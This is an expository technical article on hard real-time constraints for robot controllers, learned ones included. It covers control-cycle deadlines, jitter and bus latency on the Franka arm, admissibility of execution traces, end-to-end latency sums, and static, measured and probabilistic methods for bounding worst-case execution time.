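# Hard real-time limits on learned and autonomous robot controllers: worst-case execution time, bus latency and the validity of an execution trace

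## Control cycles, deadlines and learned controllers

A robot controller is a program that repeatedly reads the sensors, computes a command and sends it to the motors. One pass through these steps is a control cycle. In a hard real-time system, every command has a deadline, and a command that takes effect late counts as a system failure even if its value is correct.

Engineers developed the theory of such systems for short, fixed pieces of code, but many robots now run neural networks in the same loops. The humanoid robot in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, for example, keeps its balance with a single trained network that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-engineered C++. The network has to deliver its commands as punctually as the old code did.

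### One cycle of a robot arm

The Franka arm, a research robot with seven joints, is a convenient example because its manufacturer gives users access to the control loop. According to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*, a workstation PC can command the arm over Ethernet at 1 kHz. That leaves one millisecond for each cycle.

The cycle starts in the joints, where sensors measure angle, velocity and torque. The arm sends these readings to the PC, and the controller uses them to estimate the robot's state. Estimation is a separate step because sensors often measure only some observable attributes of a machine, and the controller must compute the rest (Liu, 2000, *Typical Real-Time Applications*). On the Franka arm, one such computed quantity is the force an outside object exerts on the arm.

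Next comes the control law, the formula that turns the estimated state into a command. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, write out a common one:

$$\tau = K_p(q_d - q) + K_d(\dot q_d - \dot q) + g(q)$$

Here $q$ and $\dot q$ are the measured joint angles and velocities, $q_d$ and $\dot q_d$ are the desired ones, and $\tau$ is the torques to apply. The matrix $K_p$ sets the stiffness, $K_d$ sets the damping, and $g(q)$ is the torque that holds the arm up against gravity. The arm then behaves as if a spring and a damper tied it to its target. For example, with a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian, a joint that is 0.01 radians short of its target gets one extra newton-metre. The PC sends the seven torques back to the arm, where electronics in the joints convert them into motor currents, and by then the next set of readings is due.

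Bahls, Bihler and colleagues (2019), in *Robotic Demands on On-Board Data Processing*, describe how data move over the network in the same cycle. A complete set of readings has to reach the control unit, which computes a new set of desired values that then have to reach every actuator. Data therefore cross the network twice in each cycle, and both crossings take time. Franka Robotics' *Minimum system and network requirements* accordingly requires the network round trip, the execution time of the user's program and the robot's own processing to take less than 1 ms in total.

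In a classical controller, the arithmetic is a small part of that total. Liu counts at most 10 to 20 machine instructions for one pass of a simple control law with one input and one output, whereas a neural network can need millions of operations.

### Period, deadline and jitter

Liu describes a control loop driven by a timer that interrupts the processor at fixed intervals. The period is the time between the starts of two successive cycles, which is 1 ms for the Franka arm. The deadline is the latest moment a cycle's command may take effect. It is often the end of the period, but the designer can set it earlier. In one of Liu's examples, a system reads the temperature of several furnaces every 100 ms and starts its first computation at 20 ms. If each computation must finish before the next one starts, the deadlines fall at 120 ms, 220 ms and so on. A designer who wants a quicker reaction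 can move them to 70 ms, 170 ms and so on without changing the period.

Execution time is the processor time that one run of a program takes, excluding any waiting. Response time runs from the program's release, when it may start, to its completion, including time spent waiting for other programs. A control law with an execution time of 0.3 ms that first waits 0.5 ms for the processor has a response time of 0.8 ms. The deadline applies to the response time, but any guarantee about response time has to start from the worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest execution time the program can have on the given hardware.

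Commands can all meet their deadlines and still arrive at uneven intervals. If the response time in a 1 kHz loop is 0.2 ms in one cycle, 0.9 ms in the next and 0.2 ms in the third, the motor holds the first command for 1.7 ms and the second for only 0.3 ms, although the control law assumes a steady 1 ms. This cycle-to-cycle variation in delay is called jitter, and Liu notes that some systems need a separate limit on it.

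### Predictable rather than fast

In *Introduction to Real-time Systems*, a design article for the robot software framework ROS 2, Kay (2016) defines a real-time system by its deterministic schedule, a guarantee that a certain task finishes by a certain time. He rejects the everyday use of "real-time" to mean quick. Stankovic, Son and Hansson found that some database users made the same mistake, thinking that a "real-time" database only had to be fast.

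Two hypothetical controllers for the same robot have a period of 4 ms and a deadline at the end of each period. Controller A always takes 2 ms. Controller B takes 1 ms in 99 cycles out of 100 and 10 ms in the remaining one. A meets every deadline and B does not, although B's average of 1.09 ms would rank it first in a benchmark that reported averages. When B has a slow run starting at 0 ms, its command arrives 6 ms late. The next cycle should start at 4 ms and finish by 8 ms, but it cannot start until 10 ms, so it misses its deadline too.

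Speed still matters, because controller A would miss the Franka arm's 1 ms limit every time. But an engineer would know this before switching the robot on, and could choose a longer period or a faster processor. *Real-Time Computing*, a 1994 survey by Shin and Ramanathan, defines predictability in the same way, as being able to show at design time that the system will meet all its timing constraints if certain assumptions hold. Shin and Ramanathan also acknowledge that designers often take their worst-case figures from simulation or testing, and that on rare occasions the real value can exceed the assumed one.

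### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

How much a late cycle matters depends on the kind of deadline it misses. Shin and Ramanathan call a deadline hard if missing it can be catastrophic. A deadline is firm if the result becomes useless as soon as it passes but the consequences are not very severe, and soft if the result loses value gradually after it passes. Kay classifies the deadlines of autopilots and planetary rovers as hard, those of robotic assembly lines as firm, and those of entertainment video as soft.

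The boundaries between the three terms are not sharp. Liu finds fault with each of the usual ways of separating hard from soft deadlines. If the test is the harm a late result does, people can still disagree about how much harm counts as serious. Some writers instead plot the usefulness of a result against its lateness, but there is often no natural choice of curve. A third approach calls a deadline soft if the system may miss it with some small probability, which ignores the consequences of a miss. Liu's practical definition calls a timing constraint hard if the user requires validation that the system always meets it, either by a provably correct procedure or by exhaustive simulation and testing. This definition is the most useful one for learned controllers, because validation is the difficult part for them.

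The Franka arm is a mixed case. If one cycle breaks the 1 ms limit, the arm drops the packet. It then repeats the last torques it received or, if the packet held a motion command, extrapolates the previous motion. If more than 20 packets in a row are lost, the arm stops with an error. Each deadline looks firm on its own, because a late command is worthless but the arm keeps moving. A long enough run of misses is a system failure. However, Franka Robotics' rule concerns the communication link and does not guarantee that a particular task can tolerate even one repeated torque. An arm pressing a drill against a plate may tolerate less than an arm moving through free air.

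### The layers of a robot and their rates

Robots rarely have a single control loop. Bahls and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, describe three nested loops in an arm meant for catching satellites:

- Motor control, the innermost loop, drives the motor with electrical pulses. It runs at 20 to 100 kHz on a processor inside the robot.
- Joint control regulates the position, torque or stiffness of each joint, at 0.5 to 10 kHz.
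- Cartesian control deals with the position of the hand in space. It needs readings from the whole arm, so it typically runs on a computer outside the robot, at 0.5 to 3 kHz.

Motion planning sits above all three and computes a path to the goal. The inner loops run at high rates because designers like to use control methods and stability conditions from the theory of continuous systems, and a digital controller approximates a continuous one only if it samples often enough.

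Each loop gives the loop below it a target to follow. Liu describes a helicopter flight controller in which outer loops for pitch and roll run at 30 Hz and set the targets for inner loops that run at 90 Hz.

Learned controllers have mostly been introduced at the upper levels of this hierarchy. *OpenHLM* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that walk and handle objects, gives typical figures for recent designs. A policy (a mapping from observations to actions) takes in images and language and issues whole-body commands at 10 Hz, a lighter controller turns these into joint targets at 50 Hz, and a spring-and-damper law like the one above tracks the targets. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes several other arrangements. In GR00T N1, a 10 Hz reasoning module feeds a module that generates motor actions at 120 Hz. In another system, a 2 Hz planner picks a goal in the camera image and a 30 Hz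 policy produces waypoints towards it. Figure's Helix 02 uses learning at lower levels than most systems do, with one network producing joint targets at 200 Hz and a second, with 10 million parameters, turning them into actuator commands at 1 kHz.

| Layer | Typical rate | Period | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | 20–100 kHz | 10–50 µs | Bahls and colleagues |
| Joint control | 0.5–10 kHz | 0.1–2 ms | Bahls and colleagues |
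| Cartesian control | 0.5–3 kHz | 0.33–2 ms | Bahls and colleagues |
| Learned whole-body controller | 50 Hz–1 kHz | 1–20 ms | *OpenHLM*, Figure |
| Learned policy using camera images | 10–200 Hz | 5–100 ms | *OpenHLM*, Figure |
| Slow planning or reasoning | 2–10 Hz | 100–500 ms | *Towards Agentic Robots* |

A fast control layer needs a target to follow between updates from a slower one. In *HALO* (2026), a humanoid that works alongside a person gets a new motion command every 500 ms, and its whole-body controller runs every 20 ms. The system holds each command constant until the next one arrives, so the controller follows the same command for 25 cycles. The controller may therefore meet all its own deadlines while tracking a target that is nearly half a second old. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that systems with several update rates need explicit alignment in time.

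Whether a cycle is late therefore depends on the layer. A 5 ms delay is one hundredth of a period for a 2 Hz planner but five whole periods for a 1 kHz joint loop.

### What counts as a learned controller

A learned controller acquires its mapping from sensor data to commands through training. Most are neural networks, and they vary widely in size. *Enhancing Field-Oriented Control of Electric Drives with Tiny Neural Network*, a 2025 paper, describes a network of 1,400 parameters that corrects the current reference inside an electric motor's control loop. The loop needs a new input every 33.33 µs, so the network's designers cut the number of parameters to fit within that interval.

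*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers slightly further up the scale, trained to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor. They occupy 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes. One run of the network, called an inference, takes 10 to 259 µs on a microcontroller, depending on the network, with less than 25 nanoseconds of jitter. That would be predictable enough for most classical control engineers. Inference is only part of the control cycle, however. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), a small network on a drone needs about 93 µs for inference, but the whole control loop takes about 138 µs because the program must also prepare the inputs and process the outputs.

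Vision-language-action (VLA) models are among the slowest learned controllers. They are large networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions, and they usually run on a graphics processor. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an inference latency of 100 ms as modest for such a model. The Franka arm's joint loop runs 100 cycles in that time.

A late command may be correct for the state the sensors recorded but wrong for the state the robot is in when the command arrives. In one of Wen and colleagues' simulated tasks, a latency of 100 ms cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5%, although the target, moving at 0.1 m/s, travels only a centimetre in that time.

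A trace is the timed record of everything the controller read and commanded during a run of the robot. A control cycle in the trace is admissible if it satisfies the designers' stated physical bounds, including its deadline. What does it take to show that a cycle is admissible when the controller may be anything from a dozen instructions to a vision-language-action (VLA) model? If one cycle in a run of thousands is inadmissible, is the rest of the trace still valid?

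## When a control cycle is admissible

Judging whether a control cycle is admissible requires first stating its physical bounds. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Muzy, 2026) proposes a general scheme for stating them. One of its examples is an industrial robot that picks up parts on a production line and places them elsewhere. An embedded processor computes the robot's commands, and a real-time bus carries them to the arm.

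Muzy collects the conditions under which such a robot runs into four components:

$$EC = (\Sigma, \alpha, \varphi, P)$$

- The execution semantics $\Sigma$ are the rules about what happens when. The pick-and-place controller always takes the steps of a control cycle in the same order, and a scheduler starts the sequence once per period.
- The activity measure $\alpha$ picks out the events that matter for the job. Here these are the start of a grasp, a completed placement, a switch into error recovery or a change of tool, and $\alpha$ gives their frequency per cycle.
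- The admissibility constraints $\varphi$ are the physical bounds. The WCET of the control computation must not exceed the period, bus latency must stay below a threshold, and each cycle must keep within an energy budget.
- The specified properties $P$ are what the engineers want to prove: that commands come in a fixed order, that the delay from sensor reading to actuation has an upper limit, and that no cycle misses its deadline.

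The engineers prove $P$ on a model that includes the scheduler, the bus and the mechanics of the arm. Then they run the real robot and compare its logs with the model. If the robot keeps to the same order of events and constraints, Muzy concludes that the properties proved on the model also hold for the robot. The engineers decide beforehand how close the match has to be. If the match is not close enough, for example because the computation regularly overruns, they can lengthen the period, simplify the computation or revise the constraints before repeating the comparison.

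Muzy presents the scheme as a conceptual contribution. He provides no tool and describes his examples as illustrative rather than experimentally validated. He gives no period or measured times for the pick-and-place robot. The scheme can therefore be judged only by its definitions, some of which need to be more precise before anyone could apply them to a real controller.

### Single cycles and whole runs

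Muzy cuts the robot's trace $b$ into $n$ segments, one for each control cycle, where the dot means joining end to end:

$$b = b^{(1)} \bullet b^{(2)} \bullet \cdots \bullet b^{(n)}$$

The trace is well defined only if each segment and the joined trace satisfy the constraints. Under this definition, a single inadmissible cycle invalidates the trace.

The second level is meant to catch faults that no single cycle reveals, such as gradually worsening timing. Suppose a controller with a 1 ms deadline starts out taking 0.6 ms per cycle, and a growing data structure adds 1 µs to that time every second. After five minutes, each cycle takes 0.9 ms and all 300,000 cycles have met their deadline. The first late cycle comes after 400 seconds, but a constraint on the trend across the whole trace could expose the problem well before then.

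In Muzy's formalism the constraints take activity as their input, but for this robot activity is a frequency of grasps, placements and mode changes, which contains no durations and so cannot be used to check a deadline. A cycle in which the robot starts one grasp gets the same value whether the computation took 0.2 ms or 2 ms. A summary table in the same paper lists different events for this robot, including sensor updates and actuation commands. The deadline limits the interval between a sensor reading and the resulting command, so these events could be used to check it if the log also recorded the time of each one.

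### Before the run and during it

The constraint on WCET has a problem of its own. A single cycle has an execution time but no worst-case execution time. WCET is a maximum over all inputs and hardware states, and a log does not contain it, however long the log is. The one constraint therefore conceals two different checks. If $C_k$ is the execution time in cycle $k$ and $T$ is the period, they are:

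$$\text{run time: } C_k \le T \text{ for the cycle just observed} \qquad \text{design time: } \text{WCET} \le T$$

Passing the second check guarantees that every cycle passes the first. Passing the first check, even for a million cycles in a row, does not guarantee passing the second, because a later cycle can still be late.

Tokariev and Deantoni (2026), in *Refining Timing Uncertainty from Logical Time Specification to Operation*, use "admissible" in the design-time sense. Their example is an automatic emergency brake, in which data passes from a radar sensor to a controller to a brake actuator. In their specification language, a timing budget is a range of values, and it is valid only if the system can satisfy the whole specification at every value in the range. If a budget allowed a computation 2 to 5 ms and the specification failed at 4.9 ms, the budget would be invalid, even if the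 computation nearly always took 3 ms. Engineers can later add measurements of how probable each value is, but these do not widen the range of permitted behaviour.

Run-time checks produce a different kind of evidence. *Edge-Based QoS-Aware Adaptive Task Placement* (2026) studies robots that can hand computations to a nearby server. It measures the latency from image capture to command in every control cycle and reports the fraction of cycles over the deadline, which describes only the measured run. *Stochastic Contracts for Runtime Checking of Component-based Real-time Systems* (2015) falls between the two approaches. The control engineer fixes the cycle time and permitted jitter in advance, but the limit on execution time is statistical because the components are hard to analyse. A component passes if its execution time lies within a chosen number of standard deviations of its mean. This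 limit works well for flagging unusual execution times, but it is not a WCET.

Where the check takes place also matters. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026), a paper on autonomous systems in general, treats admissibility as a property of the state at the moment an action takes effect, and notes the gap between evaluating an action and executing it. A check on the PC just before it sends a command cannot include the time the command takes to reach the robot. In *Contract-based Methodology for Developing Resilient Cyber-Infrastructure in the Industry 4.0 Era* (2020), engineers divide an end-to-end time limit among the components beforehand, and a monitoring program on the receiving computer reads the timestamps of incoming data. The Franka arm also checks commands at the receiving end. According to ROS's *Class Robot*, a reference page for the arm's programming interface, the robot accepts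 the result of the user's function only if the function finishes within a short time.

### Adding up the delays

Muzy gives the pick-and-place robot one limit for computation and another for bus latency. Suppose the period and deadline are both 1 ms and the bus limit is 0.5 ms. A cycle with 0.8 ms of computation and 0.4 ms on the bus satisfies both limits, but its command arrives after 1.2 ms.

The stages of a cycle follow one another, so their durations add up. In cycle $k$, let $B^{\text{in}}_k$ be the time the readings take to reach the controller, $W_k$ the time the program waits for the processor, $C_k$ its execution time, $B^{\text{out}}_k$ the time the command takes to reach the robot and $A_k$ the time the robot needs to process it. With a deadline $D$, counted from the moment the robot sends its readings, the cycle is on time if

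$$B^{\text{in}}_k + W_k + C_k + B^{\text{out}}_k + A_k \le D$$

At run time, this condition has to hold for the cycle in question. At design time, it has to hold for every cycle that could occur, and the simplest way to ensure that is to use the maximum of each term. The result may be too cautious, since the five maxima might never coincide, but designers who want to use a smaller total have to show that the maxima cannot coincide.

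Separate limits are still useful if they add up to no more than the deadline, because each team then has its own figure to meet. With 0.5 ms reserved for the bus, the computation in the example could take at most 0.5 ms, and less if the other two terms are not zero. *Cyber-physical system design contracts* (Derler, Lee and colleagues, 2013) proposed agreements of this kind between control and software engineers.

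If the stages overlap, so that the bus carries one command while the processor computes the next, a new command can arrive every millisecond as long as each stage takes less than a millisecond. But each command still arrives 1.2 ms after the reading it was based on.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the sum to stopping a humanoid when someone crosses a light curtain. The curtain takes 11 ms to respond. The budget lists 30–39 ms for the wireless safety link, with a ceiling of 192 ms. A worst-case bound has to use the ceiling, so these two terms total 203 ms rather than about 50 ms. The robot then needs another 5–20 ms to receive the signal. Engineers can measure this delay but cannot certify it, because that part of the chain has no safety certification.

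Inserting the maxima is reliable only when the stages run in strict sequence. Many robots run a chain of periodic tasks that pass data through memory, and a task that finishes early can increase the chain's latency. Suppose a sensor value arrives 2.5 ms into every 10 ms period. If the controller has to wait until 3 ms for another task to finish, it reads the new value. If that task finishes at 2 ms, the controller starts before the new value arrives and uses the previous one, which is 9.5 ms old. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) traces such anomalies to changes in which run of one task supplies data to which run of the next, and in when tasks read and write. A test with every task at its slowest can therefore miss the longest latency.

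### The Franka arm's millisecond

The numbers missing from the pick-and-place example are available for the Franka arm. Its manufacturer requires each cycle to satisfy the inequality above with $D$ = 1 ms.

Franka Robotics' *Troubleshooting* recommends measuring the round trip by sending the arm 10,000 test packets, one every millisecond. In its example output from 2017, the average round trip is 0.240 ms and the longest is 0.502 ms. That leaves 0.760 ms of the 1 ms cycle on average and 0.498 ms in the slowest case. The controller and the robot's own processing must share this time. The page omits the robot's processing when it repeats the rule, so a reader who relied on the page alone would overestimate the time available to the controller.

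The manufacturer's pages do not give the robot's processing time, but they include two guidelines for the controller's. In its guide to the arm's C++ library, Franka Robotics allows roughly 300 µs for the user's control loop, depending on the PC and network card. In a newer version of the troubleshooting page, it allows 500 µs between reading the robot's state and writing the command.

| | Average round trip (0.240 ms) | Longest round trip (0.502 ms) |
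|---|---|---|
| Left for controller and robot together | 0.760 ms | 0.498 ms |
| Left for the robot if the controller takes 0.300 ms | 0.460 ms | 0.198 ms |
| Left for the robot if the controller takes 0.500 ms | 0.260 ms | −0.002 ms |

If the 500 µs is all computation time, a controller that used all of it would be late in the slowest cycle even if the robot took no time. The older figure of 300 µs is safer to plan with.

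Even 0.502 ms is only the maximum measured in a ten-second test, whereas an eight-hour shift at 1 kHz has 28.8 million cycles. The mean and standard deviation can also be a poor guide to rare delays. With the test's standard deviation of 0.038 ms, a limit three standard deviations above the mean would be 0.354 ms, but the slowest packet was almost seven standard deviations above the mean.

A control cycle can also miss its deadline when the network is good. LTH's *Panda*, an issue report from a Swedish engineering faculty, describes a Franka arm that repeatedly missed its 1 ms deadline although the round trip never exceeded 0.3 ms. The example controllers supplied for the arm ran without trouble, which suggested that the lab's own controller was the cause. Facebook Research's help page for the same error lists slow computation and a slow network as common causes. The newer Franka page warns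 against habits that make a loop slow or unpredictable, such as printing text or allocating memory in every cycle.

When a packet is dropped, the Franka Robotics arm repeats the previous torques or, for a motion command, extrapolates the motion assuming constant acceleration. The arm stops if too many consecutive packets are dropped, but Franka Robotics gives the threshold both as 20 packets, or 20 ms, and as "more than 20".

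The stopping rule counts only consecutive drops. If 19 of every 20 packets came late and the twentieth came on time, the arm would never reach the 20 drops in a row that trigger a stop. The only sign of the problem would be a success rate of 5%. Franka Robotics' *libfranka 0.16.1* defines this rate as the share of the last 100 commands that the robot received.

In practice another check, which limits how fast the torque may change, would probably stop the arm first. It calculates the change from the last torque the arm used. If a controller raises the torque by 0.6 newton-metres per cycle and the arm drops one packet, the next command is 1.2 newton-metres higher than the last one used. The arm then registers twice the intended rate of change and may stop, although the controller never exceeded the limit. The library includes a rate limiter that smooths such jumps, but ROS's *CHANGELOG* records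 that the developers switched it off by default in 2022.

### Whether the definition is circular

In Muzy's scheme, the absence of deadline misses is among the properties to prove, although it seems to follow directly from the constraints. It would need no separate proof if $\varphi$ contained the full inequality for every possible cycle.

A cycle with 0.8 ms of computation and 0.4 ms on the bus satisfies both of the timing limits Muzy lists and still misses its deadline. Someone who tried to prove on the model that every cycle within the limits meets its deadline would discover this and tighten the limits. At design time, the designer reasons from limits on computation and bus time to a conclusion about the whole cycle, and that reasoning can fail.

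The argument becomes circular if the only evidence from the real robot is a log without late cycles. The engineers would infer from the log that the constraints hold, and from the constraints that the robot misses no deadlines, which the log already showed, so they would learn nothing about the next run. They need separate evidence for each bound, such as an analysis of the program for its worst-case execution time and of the bus for its latency.

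*Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) avoids this circularity by giving each part of the system a contract that lists what it assumes and what it guarantees. The controller's contract assumes that its period stays between a minimum and a maximum and that its input data are not too old. The contract for the timing part, which covers the network and clock synchronisation, guarantees both and assumes nothing about the controller. The same formula appears in both contracts, but the network designers have to establish it before the control engineers can rely on it. For the pick-and-place robot, this would mean establishing the cycle inequality from the hardware and the code, then using it to prove something further, such as that the arm never overshoots the bin.

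### What admissibility leaves open

An admissible control cycle stays within its time and resource limits. Engineers use four other terms for a controller that works, but none of them means the same as "admissible".

A set of programs is schedulable if all of them meet their deadlines even in the worst case, so one admissible cycle cannot show that the set is schedulable. The hypothetical Controller B produces mostly admissible cycles, but it is not schedulable with a 4 ms deadline because it occasionally takes 10 ms to run. A slow bus can also make a cycle inadmissible even when all the programs on the PC are schedulable.

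A control loop is stable if it settles again after a small disturbance. It can be unstable even when every command is on time. For example, if a positioning loop with a period of 100 ms moves a joint by 2.5 times its remaining error in every cycle, an error of 0.01 radians becomes −0.015, then 0.0225, and reaches 0.58 radians, or 33 degrees, after ten cycles.

A controller is functionally correct if it computes what its specification requires. A learned policy that mistakes one part for another and sends the gripper to the wrong bin is functionally incorrect, even if its commands arrive on time.

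Meeting deadlines does little to prevent harm to people and equipment, as the Franka arm shows. Franka Robotics warns that driving the arm at full speed against itself through the torque interface may cause a collision, and that the arm's monitoring features do not conform to any safety standard. The arm also has configurable safety functions, such as a speed limit of 0.2 m/s. According to the troubleshooting page, the arm cannot guarantee such a limit while a user's program controls it, so the program cannot move the arm until the user switches the function off.

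## Worst-case execution time and how it is bounded

Since no log contains a program's WCET, engineers must either derive a limit from the program and the processor or estimate one from measurements.

### Measured maximum, WCET and bound

If an engineer runs a control program a million times, the longest of those runs gives the measured maximum. The WCET also covers inputs and hardware states that never came up in the tests. A safe bound is a figure that no run can exceed. These figures always stand in the same order:

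$$\text{measured maximum} \;\le\; \text{WCET} \;\le\; \text{safe bound}$$

Engineers seldom know the actual WCET. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues complain in *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (2008) that the literature often fails to distinguish the WCET from estimates of it. An estimate, such as the measured maximum plus a margin, can be above or below the WCET. The gap between the WCET and a safe bound is called pessimism, and Schoeberl, Jellum and colleagues note in *Worst-case performance for real-time systems* (2025) that its size is usually unknown too.

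*Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* separates the timing of the code (WCET) from the timing of the schedule (response time). The response-time calculation uses WCET figures, so an underestimate can make an overloaded schedule look safe.

No method can bound the execution time of every program, because it would also solve the halting problem, and deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops is provably impossible. Real-time programmers avoid this problem by limiting how many times each loop can repeat and how deeply functions can call themselves.

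### Static analysis

Static analysis derives a bound on execution time from the code and a model of the processor, without running the program. For example, it could bound the execution time of a hypothetical program that computes torques for a seven-joint arm and scales down any that are too large.

The analysis starts by dividing the program into basic blocks. A basic block is a run of instructions that the processor can enter only at the first instruction and leave only at the last. The blocks and the possible jumps between them form the control-flow graph:

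| Block | What it does | Cycles | Next block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads the joint states | 20 | B |
| B | Computes one torque and compares it with the limit | 40 | C or D |
| C | Scales down a torque above the limit | 60 | B or E |
| D | Stores a torque within the limit | 10 | B or E |
| E | Hands over the commands | 30 | End |

Most tools build this graph from the executable, because the compiler may have rearranged the source code and only the executable contains the memory addresses.

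Next, every loop needs a limit on its iterations, because a single loop without one leaves the whole program's execution time unbounded. Here the loop runs once per joint, so seven times. Tools can work out the limit for simple counting loops, but the programmer has to supply it for others.

The cycle counts come from a model of the processor. On early processors, an engineer could add up the instruction times listed in the manual. On a modern one, the same instruction can take far longer in one run than in another, mainly because of the cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used instructions and data. *Time-Predictable Embedded Software on Multi-Core Platforms* (Chattopadhyay, Roychoudhury and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two paths, one full of multiplications and one full of additions. The multiplications take longer to compute, but the path with the additions can be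 slower because they happen to lie in memory where they cause an extra cache miss, a slow fetch from main memory.

An analysis cannot simulate every possible cache state, so it computes which instructions are certain to be in the cache at each point in the program and treats the rest as possible misses. The resulting bound is tighter if the analysis separates the first pass through a loop from later passes. Suppose a loop runs seven times, and one block in it is missing from the cache at the start, takes 50 extra cycles to load, and then stays there. An analysis that separates the passes adds the 50 cycles once, while one that keeps a single cache state for the block has to add them seven times. The analysis needs a similar model of the pipeline, which overlaps the execution of successive instructions.

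The last step finds the longest path. Listing all paths would take too long, since even this small program has $2^7 = 128$ of them. Jalle, Abella and colleagues (2013), in *Deconstructing Bus Access Control Policies for Real-Time Multicores*, used a commercial tool that combines path analysis with measured times, but static tools usually count how often each block runs instead of following individual paths. If $x_B$ is the number of times block B runs, and likewise for the others, the task is to maximise

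$$50 + 20x_A + 40x_B + 60x_C + 10x_D + 30x_E$$

subject to

$$x_A = x_E = 1, \qquad x_B = x_C + x_D, \qquad x_B \le 7$$

Under the middle condition, every run of B leads to exactly one run of C or D. The counts must be whole numbers, so this is an integer linear program, which standard solvers can handle. The maximum is 800 cycles, reached when all seven torques are above their limits. The solver has to find the true maximum, because a nearly optimal answer would be too low and therefore unsafe.

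Now suppose that the motion planner never pushes more than five torques over their limits, though nothing in the code shows this. The WCET is then 700 cycles. If no more than three torques exceeded their limits in the tests, the measured maximum is 600:

$$600 \;\le\; 700 \;\le\; 800$$

An engineer who knows about the planner can add the condition $x_C \le 5$, which lowers the bound to 700. But if someone later changes the planner, the bound may no longer be safe.

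### How far to trust a static bound

A bound is only as reliable as the processor model used to compute it. Wilhelm and colleagues write that vendors generally do not disclose enough about their processors for anyone to build and validate an accurate model. Comparing the model with measurements can reveal errors but cannot prove that there are none.

According to Hölscher, Heider and Chen (2026), in *LLTA*, the industrial tool aiT handles complex processors but is closed source and expensive, while most open tools model idealised or simulated processors. Their own open tool covers two inexpensive families of microcontrollers. They measured the time of each instruction and reverse-engineered the undocumented instruction caches. They do not claim that the resulting models are correct, and warn that any error would carry over undetected into every bound. The tool does flag a result as unsound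 when it detects that information is missing, such as the execution time of a library routine.

A safe bound can also be too high to be useful. Schoeberl and colleagues analysed a shortest-path benchmark and calculated a bound of 406 seconds. The actual run took about 0.3% of that, and no other input they tried more than doubled the measured time. The program keeps a queue of up to 1,000 nodes, and the analysis had to assume long queues where real runs mostly had short ones. Part of the overestimate therefore came from how the program was written, and they recommend fixed memory allocation and loops with reasonable limits for real-time code.

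### Measuring instead

According to Wilhelm and colleagues, the common industrial method is to run the whole program on a set of test cases and record the longest time. Engineers then add a margin. In the torque example, adding 20% to the measured 600 cycles gives 720, which is safe, but adding 10% gives 660, which is not. An engineer who does not know the WCET cannot tell which margin is enough.

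The state of the hardware makes the problem worse. If the tests run the torque program repeatedly with nothing in between, block B is still in the cache from the previous run, and the measured maximum falls to 550. On the robot, other programs may push B out of the cache between control cycles.

A hybrid method measures each block separately and combines the times as in static analysis. The tests need to run block C only once, because the integer linear program accounts for its seven executions. The combined figure therefore covers paths that the tests missed, but it may be too low if they missed a hardware state. For example, block C might take 60 cycles in every test but 90 in a state that never occurred during testing. On simple processors, engineers can sometimes start each measurement from a known worst state, but Wilhelm and colleagues consider this difficult or impossible on complex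 ones.

### Estimating rare run times

Probabilistic methods replace the single worst-case execution time (WCET) with a curve that gives, for each execution time, an upper limit on the probability that a run takes longer. They usually rely on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the probability of rare events, such as severe floods, from short records.

One version looks only at runs that took longer than some threshold $u$. If a share $p$ of the runs exceeds $u$, the model for the probability of a still longer execution time $C$ is

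$$P(C > u + y) = p\left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the excess and $\xi$ the shape of the tail. With a negative $\xi$ there is a longest possible time. With a positive $\xi$ there is none, and very long runs remain relatively likely. Suppose 1% of runs exceed 0.6 ms and $\sigma$ is 0.02 ms. A small change in $\xi$ then makes a large difference:

| Shape $\xi$ | Time exceeded with probability $10^{-6}$ | Time exceeded with probability $10^{-15}$ |
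|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.72 ms | 0.79 ms |
| +0.1 | 0.90 ms | 4.39 ms |

Both shapes predict that all but one in a million runs will finish within 1 ms. Only one of them still predicts a time within 1 ms at the lower probability of an overrun.

The lower probability comes from aviation. *Enabling TDMA Arbitration in the Context of MBPTA*, by Panić, Abella and colleagues, starts from a permitted failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour for the most critical components. A task that runs every 10 ms runs 360,000 times an hour, so its permitted probability of failure is about $10^{-15}$ per run, which is too low for any test campaign to check directly.

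*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) extrapolates more modestly, for a radar system that tracks people's posture. The system's designers measured 10,000 runs in each operating profile and found a negative $\xi$ in every profile. For their working estimate, they took the 99.9th-percentile execution time and added 5%. In the extreme-value fit, the one-in-a-million time was 0.4 to 1.3 ms higher, so the 5% margin was too small for that probability. The designers describe meeting the deadlines as an empirical property of the tested runs, not a proof.

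The extrapolation assumes that the runs are independent and follow the same distribution, which is doubtful for a robot. Successive control cycles process nearly identical sensor data, so slow cycles may come in clusters, and ten seconds of one motion contain less information than 10,000 unrelated runs. The extrapolation also assumes that the test conditions are at least as demanding as those in operation. Panić and colleagues list the factors engineers have to control to ensure this, including the initial cache state, memory addresses, execution paths and the number of programs competing for the hardware.

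The chosen model must also fit the tail of the execution-time distribution. Extreme-value theory allows three families of distribution for the largest values, and *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) cites work showing that assuming only one of them can give unsafe estimates. *Probabilistic Models for the Execution Time in Stochastic Scheduling* (2020) reports that the theory's assumptions often fail for execution times, although the theory has helped in some cases. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026), a study of industrial inspection software, rejects the extrapolation if runs are dependent or the model fits poorly, and then treats the computed values as diagnostics, not timing estimates.

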